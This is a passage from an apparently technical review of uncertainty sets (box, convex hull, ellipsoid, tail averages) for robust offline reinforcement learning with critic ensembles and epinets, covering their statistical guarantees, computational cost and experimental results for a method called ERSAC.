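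*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) illustrates the benefit of randomizing between actions with a small example. From a starting state, the agent moves to a good state, which gives a reward of 1, or a bad state, which gives 0, and then returns to the start. The first action leads to the good state with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. If p can be anything from 0 to 1, each deterministic policy has a worst-case return of 0. Choosing each action with probability 1/2 reaches the good state half the time for every p, which gives a return of 2.37 at γ = 0.9. This benefit depends on both actions sharing the same p, because an adversary that could choose a separate probability for each action could also reduce the randomized policy's return to 0.

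Grand-Clément also notes that a randomised policy can be hard to explain in practice, for example in medicine, because it leaves part of the choice of treatment to a random number generator.

Mixing actions is not always necessary when the uncertainty set links them. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) mentions work by Li and Shapiro that uses saddle points of a game to characterise when it is unnecessary. For a convex set of Q-vectors, always taking action A is optimal if the set contains a vector in which A has its lowest value in the set and is still at least as good as every other action.

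The earlier example with shared errors shows such a case. Adding 0.5 to A's value in each sample gives (8.5, 8), (2.5, 2), (6.5, 4) and (4.5, 6). The second sample is the worst for A, but A has a higher value than B even there, so an agent using the hull always takes A. The ellipsoid narrowly fails the condition because its worst-case vector for always taking A is (2.34, 2.47), where B has the slightly higher value. The best policy for the ellipsoid takes B 11% of the time, which raises the worst-case value by less than 0.01.

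### Robustness as a penalty on the policy

Since the ellipsoid's penalty depends on the policy, robustness can also be seen as a form of regularisation. Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2023) develop this view for transition and reward sets in *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, following earlier work linking the two. For the (s,a)-rectangular sets they study, the worst case subtracts a fixed amount from each action's value, while for the s-rectangular sets the amount also depends on the policy.

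If the set limits the sum of the squared errors in a state, the penalty is c‖π‖. Here ‖π‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared action probabilities, and c depends on the size of the set and on how much the next-state values vary. This is the ellipsoid's penalty when all actions have equal and uncorrelated errors. Like the ridge term, it is largest for a deterministic policy and smallest for a uniform one. If the set instead limits only the largest error of any action, the penalty is c for every policy, as with a box whose sides are all equal.

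Kumar and colleagues compare this penalty to entropy regularisation, because both encourage the agent to spread its probability across actions. But the designer usually sets one entropy weight for all states, whereas c is larger in states with more uncertainty. Entropy regularisation also leads to a softmax policy, which gives every action some probability, while the robust policy uses a threshold. With squared errors, the robust policy ignores actions whose values are below the threshold and takes the others with probabilities proportional to how far their values are above it.

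The earlier example with means of 5 and 4 fits this pattern, with c = 2. The threshold is 3.18, so A lies 1.82 above it and B 0.82 above it, and the policy takes A with probability 69% and B with probability 31%. It would never take a third action with a mean of 3 and an independent error of the same size.

### An ellipsoid on the weights

The strongest guarantees for this kind of set come from linear models. Zanette, Wainwright and Brunskill (2021), in *Provable Benefits of Actor-Critic Methods for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an algorithm called PACLE, for problems with a fixed number of time steps. An action value is φ(s, a)·w, where φ(s, a) is a list of d known features and w is a list of d weights. At each time step, the critic fits weights ŵ to the data by least squares and then allows every w that satisfies

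(w − ŵ)ᵀ Λ (w − ŵ) ≤ β².

The matrix Λ is the identity plus the sum of φφᵀ over the recorded steps, and β sets the size of the ellipsoid. More data in a direction of feature space makes the ellipsoid narrower in that direction. The critic chooses the weights for all time steps together to minimise the policy's value in the starting state, and the actor then improves the policy by mirror descent.

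Zanette and colleagues prove that the learned policy falls short of any other policy π by at most twice the sum, over time steps, of

β √(φ̄ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ̄),

plus an optimisation error and an error for any misfit of the linear model. Here φ̄ is the average feature vector that π encounters at that time step. The penalty thus applies to the average over states and actions, and uncertainty in opposite directions cancels. If A has the features (1, 0) and B has (−1, 0), a coin flip between them has an average feature vector of zero. Its value is exactly zero for any weights, so there is nothing to be uncertain about.

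An earlier algorithm, PEVI, subtracts a separate penalty proportional to √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ) from each action's value. In the example, A, B and the coin flip would all incur the full penalty. Jiang and Xie conclude that PEVI needs data in every feature direction that the policy encounters, while a guarantee like PACLE's needs data only in the direction of the average feature vector. PEVI's approach corresponds to using the policy-weighted average of the standard deviations, and PACLE's to using the standard deviation of the policy's value.

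PACLE's bound is also better than PEVI's by a factor of √d, or 10 with 100 features, but Zanette and colleagues attribute this to a simpler class of functions, not to the averaging. PACLE's action values remain linear after the critic makes them pessimistic, so the proof has to control errors only for functions with d weights. PEVI's bonuses add a d-by-d matrix to each function, and covering this much larger class requires wider confidence intervals. A method could therefore gain from averaging without gaining the factor of √d. Zanette and colleagues also prove a lower bound showing that, with enough data, no algorithm can do better than PACLE by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

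Little of this transfers directly to ERSAC. PACLE applies one weight vector to all states at a time step, which prevents the adversary from making contradictory choices in different states, whereas ERSAC chooses a worst case in each state separately. PACLE's critic also optimises over all time steps at once, and Jiang and Xie note that practical versions of PSPI lose their guarantee when they use step-by-step Bellman updates. Zanette and colleagues report no experiments, so their result supports penalising a policy's overall uncertainty but doesn't show how well this works with neural networks.

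### When mixing does not hedge

Mixing actions protects the agent only if their errors differ. Suppose two actions lead to the same poorly understood state, so that their true errors are perfectly correlated, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the sampled errors are uncorrelated, the ellipsoid's penalty for a coin flip between the actions at Υ = 2 is 1.41 instead of 2. The worst-case value is then 0.59 too high, and the agent mixes in the second action for protection it does not provide. ERSAC is especially prone to this mistake because its shared target removes the correlation that comes from a common next state.

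Optimising the policy makes the problem worse, because the actor searches for mixtures whose sampled values are all high, whereas the comparison of penalties assumed a policy fixed in advance. With only the two samples (10, 4) and (6, 9), the actor can find the mixture that has the same value under both and therefore no penalty, even though a third network might give both actions low values. Zanette and colleagues guard against this by making their ellipsoid large enough for the guarantee to hold for all the policies the actor might try. Neither a hull of N samples nor an ellipsoid sized to cover a share of them includes such a correction.

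The box avoids both problems because its worst case is the same however the errors are correlated. If the sampled intervals contain the true action values, the box's worst-case value is a valid lower bound for every policy, including one the actor chose after seeing the samples. The hull and the ellipsoid can give higher worst-case values, but these depend on the sampled correlations being accurate. Those correlations are more trustworthy with many samples, few actions and a sampler that carries uncertainty over from later states.

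The agent also has to sample its actions from the mixture. Many systems train a randomised policy but always take its most probable action when deployed. In the example with the small advantage, an agent trained with the hull would then take A every time, and its lowest value under any sample would fall from 4.33 to 2.5, the same as for an agent trained with the box.

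## How much of the distribution each set represents

A set can represent the sampled distribution by preserving features such as the correlation between two actions' values, or by enclosing a large share of the distribution. It may do one without the other. For example, with 18 actions and 100 samples, a convex hull preserves every policy's lowest sampled value exactly, but a new sample almost always falls outside the hull.

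### What each shape preserves

The box preserves the range of each action's value but loses all correlation between actions. With 18 actions, it depends on 36 numbers, two for each action. An ellipsoid depends on 190 numbers, made up of 18 means, 171 variances and covariances, and a radius. It preserves averages, spreads and linear correlations, but not skew. This is why one unusually high sample could lower its worst case in the earlier example. The convex hull preserves correlation, skew and extremes, and with 100 samples it can depend on all 1,800 sampled values.

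The hull also fills the gaps between clusters. If half the samples lie near (8, 2) and half near (2, 8), the hull contains (5, 5), although no network produced a vector near it. Filling these gaps does not change the worst-case value, because one of the samples always attains it.

A more serious loss is that the hull and the box do not reflect how often each value was sampled. Suppose there is one action, and 99 of 100 samples give it a value of 8 while one gives it a value of 2. The hull and the box run from 2 to 8, as they would if the samples were split evenly between the two values. The ellipsoid also runs from 2 to 8 for an even split, at any coverage level, but with a single low sample the 90% ellipsoid runs only from 7.88 to 8.

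Distributions with the same mean and covariance produce the same ellipsoid. For example, suppose one group of samples is (2, 5), (8, 5), (5, 2) and (5, 8), so only one action's value differs from 5 in each sample. A second group is (2.88, 2.88), (2.88, 7.12), (7.12, 2.88) and (7.12, 7.12), so both values differ from 5 in every sample. Both groups have a mean of (5, 5), variances of 4.5 and zero covariance.

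| Worst-case value | One value differs from 5 | Both values differ from 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip, box | 2 | 2.88 |
| Coin flip, hull | 3.5 | 2.88 |
| Coin flip, ellipsoid | 2.88 | 2.88 |
| Always A, box | 2 | 2.88 |
| Always A, hull | 2 | 2.88 |
| Always A, ellipsoid | 2 | 2 |

Mixing actions helps in the first group, where the two values are never low together, and the hull reflects this. The ellipsoid is the same circle of radius 3 for both groups, and for each policy its worst case is the lower of the two hulls' worst cases.

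### Which sets contain which

The box and the full-coverage ellipsoid both contain the hull, but a 90% ellipsoid does not always contain it, as the interval from 7.88 to 8 shows.

The box sometimes contains the ellipsoid, sometimes fits inside it, and sometimes does neither. In the first group above, the circle fits inside the box and touches all four sides. In the second group, the box fits inside the circle, with its corners on the circle.

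### The chance of enclosing a new sample

Suppose the sampler draws N Q-vectors independently from a continuous distribution and then draws one more. For a single action, the new value is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking, so it falls outside the sampled range with probability 2/(N + 1). Adding up this risk over the actions shows that the box encloses the whole new Q-vector with probability at least

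1 − 2|A|/(N + 1).

With 100 samples, the box spanning the smallest and largest sampled value of each action has a probability of at least 0.96 of containing a new sampled vector for two actions, and at least 0.64 for 18. The exact probability depends on the correlations between the action values. For 18 actions, it is 0.98 if all the values move together and 0.70 if they are independent. With only ten samples and 18 independent values, it is below 0.03.

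The hull encloses much less. If N is at most |A|, the samples lie in a flat slice of the space, so the hull has zero volume and a new continuous draw falls outside it with probability 1. Even with more samples than actions, the hull can still miss a typical new draw. With 18 independent, normally distributed values, a new draw typically lies about 4.2 standard deviations from the mean, but the farthest of 100 samples in that direction is only about 2.5 standard deviations out.

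An ellipsoid can also enclose less of the distribution than its coverage level, because the same samples determine its shape and radius. For normally distributed Q-vectors and N = 100, the sample-based 90% ellipsoid encloses about 89% of new draws with two actions but about 66% with 18. With 20 critics and 18 actions, even the full-coverage ellipsoid encloses about 0.1% of new draws.

These figures matter less because the learner uses only the worst-case value. For a policy π fixed in advance, each sampled vector q gives one value, π·q. A new draw's value is below the hull's worst case only if it is the lowest of the N + 1 values, which has probability 1/(N + 1), or about 1% at N = 100, for any number of actions. Most draws outside the hull do not give this policy a value below the hull's worst case.

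*Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) derives this probability as a special case of a more general result. If the learner discards the r lowest values and uses the next one as its bound, the probability is (r + 1)/(N + 1). The paper also describes how much the probability depends on which samples were drawn. With N = 100 and nothing discarded, there is a 95% chance that less than 3% of the distribution lies below the bound.

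### When the same samples determine the policy

The 1/(N + 1) result requires a policy that does not depend on the samples. An actor trained against an ensemble violates this condition, because training selects a policy that does well under those N networks.

The scenario approach, a theory from robust optimisation, addresses this problem. The decision-maker draws N scenarios, imposes one constraint for each, and asks how likely the resulting decision is to violate the constraint from a new scenario. Campi and Calafiore, in *Decision making in an uncertain environment*, show that worst-case games fit this form. With a hull, the agent chooses a policy π and a number t to maximise t subject to π·qᵢ ≥ t for every sample qᵢ. The decision has |A| free variables, namely |A| − 1 probabilities and t.

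The probability of a violation follows from counting the samples that determine the solution. A support constraint is one whose removal would change the solution. According to *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016), a convex problem never has more support constraints than decision variables, however large N is. Now imagine solving the problem with N + 1 samples. If the last sample is not a support constraint, the solution would have been the same without it, so the policy from the first N samples also satisfies it. Since every sample is equally likely to be last, the probability of a violation is at most

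|A|/(N + 1).

At N = 100, this is 2% for two actions and 18% for 18, compared with 1% for a fixed policy. The extra risk arises because the best policy depends on the samples. In the example with a small advantage for A, two samples, (2.5, 8) and (4.5, 4), tie at the best policy and together determine it. A policy that mixes more actions generally depends on more samples, so hedging, which is an advantage of the hull, also makes its bound less reliable.

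Discarding samples adds to the risk here too. O'Sullivan and colleagues give a bound of (r + |A|)/(N + 1) if the learner repeatedly solves the problem and removes all the current support samples. For other discarding rules, the bound has an additional factor that can be very large.

*Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) proposes satisfying the sampled constraints by a margin. In one of its examples, a solution without a margin satisfies five sampled constraints but violates 20% of all possible constraints, and adding a margin eliminates the violations. For a worst-case value t, however, a constant margin would lower t by that amount and leave the policy unchanged.

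The theorem covers an unrestricted policy in a single state. ERSAC's actor is a neural network that shares its weights across states, so the optimisation is not convex and the number of decision variables far exceeds N. The ensemble members also train on a shared target, so they are not strictly independent draws.

Campi and Calafiore suggest testing the finished decision on fresh samples, which avoids the theory. Their formula requires 738 samples to estimate the violation probability to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. This would be impractical with an ensemble, since each sample requires training another network, but an epinet can produce the samples with little extra computation. An epinet that draws new noise for every batch also comes closer to the fixed-policy case, because the current policy has not been fitted to the current draws.

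### Why the coverage level is not the confidence of the bound

If the sampler is Gaussian with a known mean and covariance, the worst-case value over a 90% ellipsoid is a lower bound on a policy's value that holds with much higher than 90% probability. The policy's value is normally distributed, so it falls more than 1.28 standard deviations below its mean in 10% of cases. A 90% bound for that policy therefore needs a radius of only 1.28, whatever the number of actions.

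| Number of actions | 2 | 4 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius of the 90% ellipsoid | 2.15 | 2.79 | 5.10 |
| Chance that a given policy's value is below its bound | 1.6% | 0.26% | 1 in 6 million |
| Share of the distribution within radius 1.28 | 56% | 20% | 0.00002% |

With 18 actions, the set that gives an exact 90% bound for each policy contains practically none of the distribution, because almost every Q-vector is far from the mean in some direction, though rarely in the direction that determines a given policy's value.

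*Data-Driven Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus, 2014) gives a general condition under which a convex set provides a bound with confidence 1 − ε. For policies, the condition is that each policy's worst-case value over the set is no higher than the ε-quantile of that policy's value. The set does not have to contain a fraction 1 − ε of the distribution, and the paper recommends smaller sets because they are less conservative.

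Petrik and Russell (2019) make the same point about uncertain transition probabilities in *Beyond Confidence Regions*. They explain that a 90% region provides a stronger guarantee than the learner needs, because with 90% probability its bounds hold for all policies at once, and the learner deploys only one. In a Bayesian analysis, the data are given and the true environment is random, so a policy computed from the data counts as fixed even though the learner optimised it. A radius of 1.28 is therefore enough for the optimised policy too, provided the learner knows the distribution exactly, as with a linear epinet. The scenario correction is necessary only when a finite set of draws stands in for the distribution.

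Petrik and Russell tested this on a single value update with five possible next states, using bounds meant to hold with 95% confidence. Bounds from confidence regions failed in 0% of 200 simulated datasets. Their own method, which fits the set to the value function the learner computes, failed in about 5%, as intended. But on two complete decision problems, it also failed 0% of the time, so it was still too cautious.

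In *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024) optimize the percentile criterion, the highest return that a policy achieves in a chosen share of plausible environments. They prove that, for large datasets, a region of transition probabilities is too large in some directions by a factor of at least the ratio of the two kinds of radius. For Q-vectors, the corresponding ratio is 1.7 with two actions and 4.0 with 18.

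In one example from Lobo and colleagues, an action leads to one of three states with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1, and the average probability of the bad state is about 4%. The worst case over an 80% region has an expected reward of 0.025, while they put the 20th percentile of the expected reward at 0.17 (an exact calculation gives 0.15). They also propose an algorithm that applies the quantile directly in each update without building a set. In an inventory problem, it achieved a robust return of 458, compared with 370 and 199 for two standard regions. A region with optimised weights reached 454, so improving the shape closed most of the gap.

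Some of the extra radius is useful because a confidence level that applies to a single state does not carry over to the whole policy. Lobo and colleagues divide the permitted failure probability by the number of states so that the bound holds in all of them. With 50 states and 90% overall confidence, each state needs a radius of 2.88, which is larger than the radius of the 90% ellipsoid for two or four actions. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) warns that such corrections become impractical with many states and actions.

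### Trimming and tail averages

The hull has no coverage level, but a learner can make it less extreme by discarding samples. For a fixed policy and 100 samples, discarding the nine lowest policy values gives a bound with 90% confidence. If the values are normally distributed, this bound lies about 1.3 standard deviations below the mean, compared with about 2.5 when all samples are kept.

Discarding the lowest-valued samples separately for each policy can give a random mixture of two actions a lower bound than either action alone. Suppose ten samples give actions A and B a value of 10, except that A is worth 0 in one sample and B is worth 0 in another. After dropping the lowest value, always taking A has a bound of 10, and so does always taking B. Choosing between them with a fair coin is worth 5 in two samples, so dropping one of them leaves a bound of 5. No set of Q-vectors can produce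 these three bounds, because the worst case of a mixture over a set is never lower than the same mixture of the actions' worst cases. Discarding the same samples for every policy avoids this problem but requires a rule for deciding which samples are outliers.

Averaging the lowest values instead of discarding them avoids both difficulties. In finance, this tail average is called conditional value at risk. For a share ε of the samples, the corresponding set is

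{ λ₁q₁ + … + λ_N q_N : 0 ≤ λᵢ ≤ 1/(εN), and the λᵢ sum to one }.

This set is the hull with a limit on the weight of each sample. It is the whole hull at ε = 1/N and only the mean at ε = 1. For the four samples with opposed errors and ε = 0.5, the coin flip's worst case is 4.5, between the hull's 4 and the average of 5. Raising a sampled value never lowers a tail average, so the standard convergence proof works here, though it fails for the ellipsoid.

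The convex hull of draws from a Gaussian sampler keeps growing as N increases, but the tail-average set converges. For normally distributed values and ε = 0.1, the worst case in the limiting set is about 1.75 standard deviations below the mean.

Bertsimas and colleagues note that the simple version has no guarantee for finite N, because the samples may under-represent the tail. For distributions with a known, finite list of possible values, they restore the guarantee by also letting the probabilities of those values vary within the confidence region of a statistical test. With few data, the set is as large as the hull of all possible values, and it shrinks towards the tail-average set as more data are collected.

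### Sets of distributions

The adversary can instead choose a distribution of Q-vectors rather than a single Q-vector. Chenreddy and Delage note that this also reduces to a set of Q-vectors. The agent's expected value depends only on the distribution's mean, so the set contains the means of all permitted distributions. The tail-average set is an example, where the adversary can reweight the samples up to a limit.

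Suppose the uncertainty set lets an adversary reweight the sampled Q-vectors only as far as sampling error in their mean could justify. At 90% confidence, the penalty is 1.28/√N standard deviations, or 0.13 at N = 100, and it shrinks to zero as N grows, even if the Q-vectors still disagree widely. Such a set protects against having drawn too few samples, but the disagreement between samples is the epistemic uncertainty the learner is supposed to guard against. Chenreddy and Delage build their sets from the sampled Q-vectors to guard against this disagreement, and leave combining the two approaches to future work.

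### Calibration and the true action values

Conformal prediction can correct an ellipsoid that encloses less than its coverage level. The learner computes the mean and covariance from some draws, then measures the distances of other draws from that mean. If there are 99 of these other draws and the radius is the 90th smallest distance, the ellipsoid encloses a new draw with probability 90%, for any continuous distribution. This method again suits an epinet better than an ensemble.

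This probability, like all the others in this section that refer to new draws, is about the sampler's distribution. It applies to the true action values only if they behave like another draw from the sampler, and a sampler that has collapsed to a wrong value would pass the test perfectly. Smaller errors also matter. If the sampler's standard deviation is half what it should be, a bound with radius 1.28 fails 26% of the time instead of 10%. The failure rate is 14% at a radius of 2.15 and 0.5% at 5.10. An ellipsoid that is too large for its stated purpose can therefore happen to compensate for an overconfident sampler.

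Calibrating against recorded data instead of further draws is harder, because nobody observes the true Q-vectors. The returns in the dataset come from the behaviour policy, not the policy the agent is learning. *UNIQ*, a 2026 method for offline learning, uses Bellman residuals as a substitute. For each held-out step in the dataset, it computes the difference between the estimated value of the current state and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It divides the ensemble's disagreement by a high quantile of these differences and learns more pessimistic values where the ratio is large.

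In a single run on one hopper dataset, the score was 59.3 with the calibrated rescaling and 16.1 without it. But the paper describes the quantile as a global scale factor, not a guarantee for individual states. Its coverage holds only at the moment of calibration because the networks keep changing. The residuals also include randomness in the environment, and an error shared by all states barely affects them. With γ = 0.99, overestimating every state by 10 changes each residual by only 0.1.

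## What each set costs to compute

Generating the samples makes calibration compute-intensive for an ensemble, and it also takes the largest share of the computation in ordinary training. Producing N Q-vectors usually takes far more arithmetic than building a box, a hull or an ellipsoid from them.

### Producing the samples

For every recorded step in a minibatch, ERSAC computes one worst case at the next state for the training target and another at the current state for the actor. Each worst case requires the outputs of N critics. In LunarLander, a state consists of 8 numbers and there are 4 actions. A critic with two hidden layers of 256 units performs about 69,000 multiplications per state, so 100 critics perform 6.9 million. Memory also grows with N. For each critic weight, the learner stores the weight and its target copy, and the widely used Adam optimiser stores two running averages,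 for a total of four numbers.

Running time grows more slowly than the amount of arithmetic because a graphics processor can evaluate many networks in parallel. An and colleagues could therefore use 250 times as many critics in about twice the time. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows the same effect with an ensemble of environment models, where simulating 20 times as many trajectories took 1.7 times as long.

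Sharing weights between the critics saves time and memory. On one hopper dataset, the shared-weight ensemble of Nguyen and colleagues took 17.8 seconds per epoch and 0.97 GB of graphics memory. PBRL, an earlier method with separate critics, took 103 seconds and 1.8 GB. Part of the time difference arises because PBRL also evaluates extra actions from outside the data and the newer method updates its policy only every second step.

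The number of evaluations can also grow with N² instead of N. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) gives each of five critics its own minibatch but averages all five critics in every target. Each critic then needs five values at its own next states, which makes 25 evaluations, and training took 8.1 times as much computation as a single-network baseline. ERSAC avoids this by using one minibatch and one target for all critics. Independent targets like those in MSG would also avoid it, because each critic needs only its own value at the next state.

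### Counting operations

For the box, the learner finds the lowest of N values for each action, which takes about N|A| comparisons. For the hull, it computes the N averages π·qᵢ, which takes N|A| multiplications, and picks the lowest.

An ellipsoid takes more computation if its radius comes from the samples. Building the covariance matrix takes about N|A|² multiplications, inverting it takes about |A|³, and measuring the distances of all the samples takes another N|A|². Ignoring constant factors, the total is N|A|² + |A|³. With 100 critics, the total is 1,664 operations for 4 actions and 38,232 for 18, compared with 400 and 1,800 for the box or the hull.

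The largest of these numbers is less than 1% of the 6.9 million multiplications in the critics. The ellipsoid would need as many multiplications as the critics at about 200 actions. With that many actions, the 100 samples would all lie at the same distance from the mean, √(N − 1), so the learner could skip the calculation.

### The hull without its faces

Computing a hull usually means finding its facets, the flat faces that bound it, and the number of facets can grow exponentially with the dimension. The hull of 100 points can have up to 4,850 facets in four dimensions and about 860 billion in 18. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC* (2019) reports this problem in a controller that has to keep a safety margin for every disturbance in a set. The hull of the observed samples typically had so many facets that the margins took a great deal of computation.

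The worst case is the lowest of the N averages, so a learner can find it without computing the facets. The learner can also test whether a new Q-vector lies in the hull by solving a linear program for the weights λᵢ, which doesn't require the facets either.

With 18 actions, a box has only 36 facets but 262,144 corners. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) finds that listing the corners of box-type sets of transition probabilities quickly becomes infeasible. But for a box of Q-vectors, the learner knows the worst corner in advance, so it doesn't have to search for it.

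Both shortcuts depend on the objective π·q being linear in q. The survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) notes that the robust version of an arbitrary convex problem is in general intractable, and that much of the field therefore looks for combinations of objectives and sets that remain solvable.

### The ellipsoid without a matrix

With a fixed radius, the mean and standard deviation of the N numbers π·qᵢ give the worst-case value without a covariance matrix. The actor also needs the worst-case Q-vector, which the learner can compute without the matrix too. Let vᵢ be the difference between π·qᵢ and the average of these values. The entry for action a is

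μ(a) − Υ × (average over i of vᵢqᵢ(a)) / (standard deviation of π·qᵢ).

For the four samples with opposed errors and a policy that takes A 75% of the time, the differences vᵢ are 1.5, −1.5, 1 and −1. Their standard deviation is 1.27, and the averages of vᵢqᵢ(a) are 2.75 for A and −1.75 for B. With Υ = √2, the worst-case vector is (1.95, 6.94), and the full matrix formula gives the same vector. This calculation takes about N|A| operations, as the hull calculation does.

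A linear epinet needs no samples for this step. A policy's value is π·μ + b̄·z, where b̄ is the policy-weighted average of the vectors b(a), so its standard deviation is the length of b̄. In the earlier example with b(A) = (2, 1) and b(B) = (−1, −2), choosing between A and B by coin flip gives b̄ = (0.5, −0.5), which has length 0.71. The pseudocode of Chenreddy and Delage instead builds the whole covariance matrix from the products b(a)·b(a′), which gives the same result.

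| Operations per state | 4 actions | 18 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Box or hull, 100 samples | 400 | 1,800 |
| Ellipsoid, 100 samples, estimated radius | 1,664 | 38,232 |
| Ellipsoid, 100 samples, fixed radius | 400 | 1,800 |
| Ellipsoid, linear epinet with 8 noise inputs | 32 | 144 |

Training a linear epinet doesn't require samples either. Averaged over z, its loss for a recorded step is exactly

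(μ(s, a) − y)² + ‖b(a) − σ̄c‖²,

apart from the penalty on large weights. The first term trains the mean towards the target, and the second trains the spread towards the artificial noise. Chenreddy and Delage's pseudocode still draws N noise vectors in each step, so an implementation could save a little more by using this formula.

### Measured running times

Chenreddy and Delage timed five variants on LunarLander, using 100,000 recorded steps from a risk-neutral behaviour policy and averaging over ten random seeds.

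| Variant | Seconds per epoch | Relative to SAC-N |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-N (box) | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| Convex hull, ensemble | 0.42 | 1.2 |
| Ellipsoid, ensemble | 0.56 | 1.6 |
| Ellipsoid, sampled epinet | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| Ellipsoid, closed-form epinet | 0.10 | 0.3 |

These times can be compared only with each other, because an epoch is 1,000 gradient steps for An and colleagues but a single minibatch in Chenreddy and Delage's pseudocode.

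Operation counts explain little of the ranking. The box and the hull need about the same number of operations, yet the hull took 20% longer. With 100 critics of the size described above, estimating the ellipsoid would add about 0.02% to the arithmetic, but the ellipsoid took 60% longer than the box. Most of the extra time probably comes from running many small operations, such as inverting matrices and ranking distances, one after another, which is inefficient on a graphics processor. If so, a fixed-radius ellipsoid over an ensemble should take about as long as the hull, but Chenreddy and Delage did not time one.

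The closed form made the epinet six times faster because it removes both the sampling and the estimation of the covariance and radius. The ensemble results show roughly how much each contributes. The ensemble ellipsoid took 0.46 seconds longer than the closed form. Switching from the ellipsoid to a box, which still needs every critic, saves 0.21 seconds of that. Most of the remaining 0.25 seconds presumably comes from running one network instead of N.

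The sampled epinet was slightly slower than the ensemble, although it runs its mean network only once per state. On a task this small, the mean network may need so little compute that running it only once saves little time. The saving could be larger with image inputs, where most of the computation happens before the heads.

Chenreddy and Delage give no memory figures. For the Atari games, which have up to 18 actions, they report scores but no running times. The accuracy of the inverse is also unknown. Suppose the critics' shared error has a standard deviation of 10, and their disagreement about the difference between two actions has a standard deviation of 0.01. The variances then differ by a factor of a million. Single-precision arithmetic carries about seven digits, so the inverse may have only one reliable digit. An error in the inverse changes the estimated radius, and therefore the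 penalty. The fixed-radius formulas avoid this risk.

### Fewer critics and larger batches

Because the samples dominate the cost, a learner can also save by using fewer critics. EDAC does this with its diversity penalty, which compares every pair of critics but doesn't need a separate calculation for each pair. If gᵢ is the normalised gradient of critic i, the similarities add up to

sum over i ≠ j of gᵢ·gⱼ = ‖sum of gᵢ‖² − sum of ‖gᵢ‖²,

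so the cost grows with N instead of N². EDAC took 30.8 seconds per epoch in An and colleagues' comparison, against 44.1 for SAC-N with 500 critics, and used 1.8 GB of memory instead of 5.1.

However, time per epoch can be a poor guide to total training time. Nikulin and colleagues measured how long each method took to come within two points of its published score. SAC-N took a median of just under two hours, but up to nine on some datasets. EDAC took about as long overall because it needed more steps. Larger batches, which they proposed in 2022, shortened training by a factor of three to four on average.

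Larger batches did not save memory. With at most 50 critics and batches of 10,000, the method used up to 5.4 GB, slightly more than SAC-N with 500 critics and batches of 256. Each update evaluates critics on up to 500,000 state-action pairs in total, compared with 128,000 for SAC-N, so the gain comes from needing fewer updates and from the processor's efficiency with large batches.

Newer results on batch size are mixed. *SMAC* (2026) found that larger batches consistently improved its method's offline performance. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, studied agents that collect their own data and found that the best batch size depends on network size. With narrow networks, larger batches reduced the error on training data but often increased it on held-out steps. Wide networks tolerated much larger batches. The researchers traced the problem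 to poor training targets by training a second critic only to fit the first one's targets. When the first critic was narrow, the second had a high held-out error whatever its own size. If the same holds offline, a learner that uses larger batches and fewer critics may need wider critics, which would reduce the saving.

Other recent methods need few critics because they don't rely on an ensemble to recognise unfamiliar actions. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) uses a diffusion model instead, and reports that two critics did about as well as four on two halfcheetah datasets. Two critics would be of little use for building a hull or an ellipsoid, because two samples span only a line segment.

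### Continuous actions

All the ERSAC experiments use a finite list of actions, so one pass through a critic gives the complete Q-vector. If an action is a list of real numbers, such as the forces on a robot's joints, a Q-vector has infinitely many entries, so the learner can evaluate the critics only at a sample of actions.

SAC-N draws one next action a′ for each recorded step. With one action, the hull and the box both give minᵢ qᵢ(a′), because the average over one action is that action's value. The average of this minimum over draws of a′ is the box's worst case. An ellipsoid also ignores correlations between actions when only one is drawn, and subtracts a multiple of that action's standard deviation.

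With M sampled actions a₁, …, a_M, the hull's estimate is

minᵢ (qᵢ(a₁) + … + qᵢ(a_M))/M.

On average, this estimate is never above the exact value, and it approaches that value as M grows. For the coin-flip policy with opposed errors, the exact value is 4. Two draws pick the same action half the time, giving a worst case of 2, and different actions otherwise, giving a worst case of 4, so the expected estimate is 3. It is 2 with one draw and 3.5 with three. Increasing M therefore moves the learner from the box towards the hull.

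Every critic has to evaluate the same M actions. If each critic sampled its own actions, even identical critics would produce different averages, and this sampling noise would look like epistemic uncertainty. Evaluating several actions also takes more computation, because a critic for continuous actions usually takes the action as an input and returns a single value. With 50 critics and 10 actions, each next state requires 500 evaluations instead of 50.

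An ellipsoid's radius should not depend on M, the number of sampled actions. The chi-square radius at 90% coverage grows from 1.64 for one action to 4.00 for ten, so a learner that sampled more actions to estimate a policy's value more accurately would also become more pessimistic. With a fixed radius and a linear epinet, the learner can average b(a) over the sampled actions and use the length of that average as the standard deviation, without computing a covariance matrix.

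## What the experiments show

Chenreddy and Delage tested ERSAC on four small problems (machine replacement, RiverSwim, CartPole and LunarLander) and five Atari games, all with a finite set of actions. On the small problems, the 90% ellipsoid scored 3 to 28 points higher than the box when data were scarce, on a scale where a strong reference policy scores 100. With more data, the gap mostly shrank to a few points, and the box sometimes scored higher in machine replacement.

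### Tasks and datasets

In RiverSwim, a swimmer in a chain of states can drift downstream to a small reward or swim upstream, often without progress, to a large one. RiverSwim and machine replacement are tabular tasks, with few enough states to list in a table. In CartPole and LunarLander, the state is a list of continuous measurements, so the critics have to generalise from recorded states to similar ones.

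For each small task, Chenreddy and Delage generated nine datasets by combining three sizes with three behaviour policies. In the tabular tasks, the sizes were 10, 100 and 1,000 recorded steps per state. In CartPole and LunarLander, they were 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 steps in total. A landing usually takes a few hundred steps, so the smallest LunarLander dataset contains only a handful of landings.

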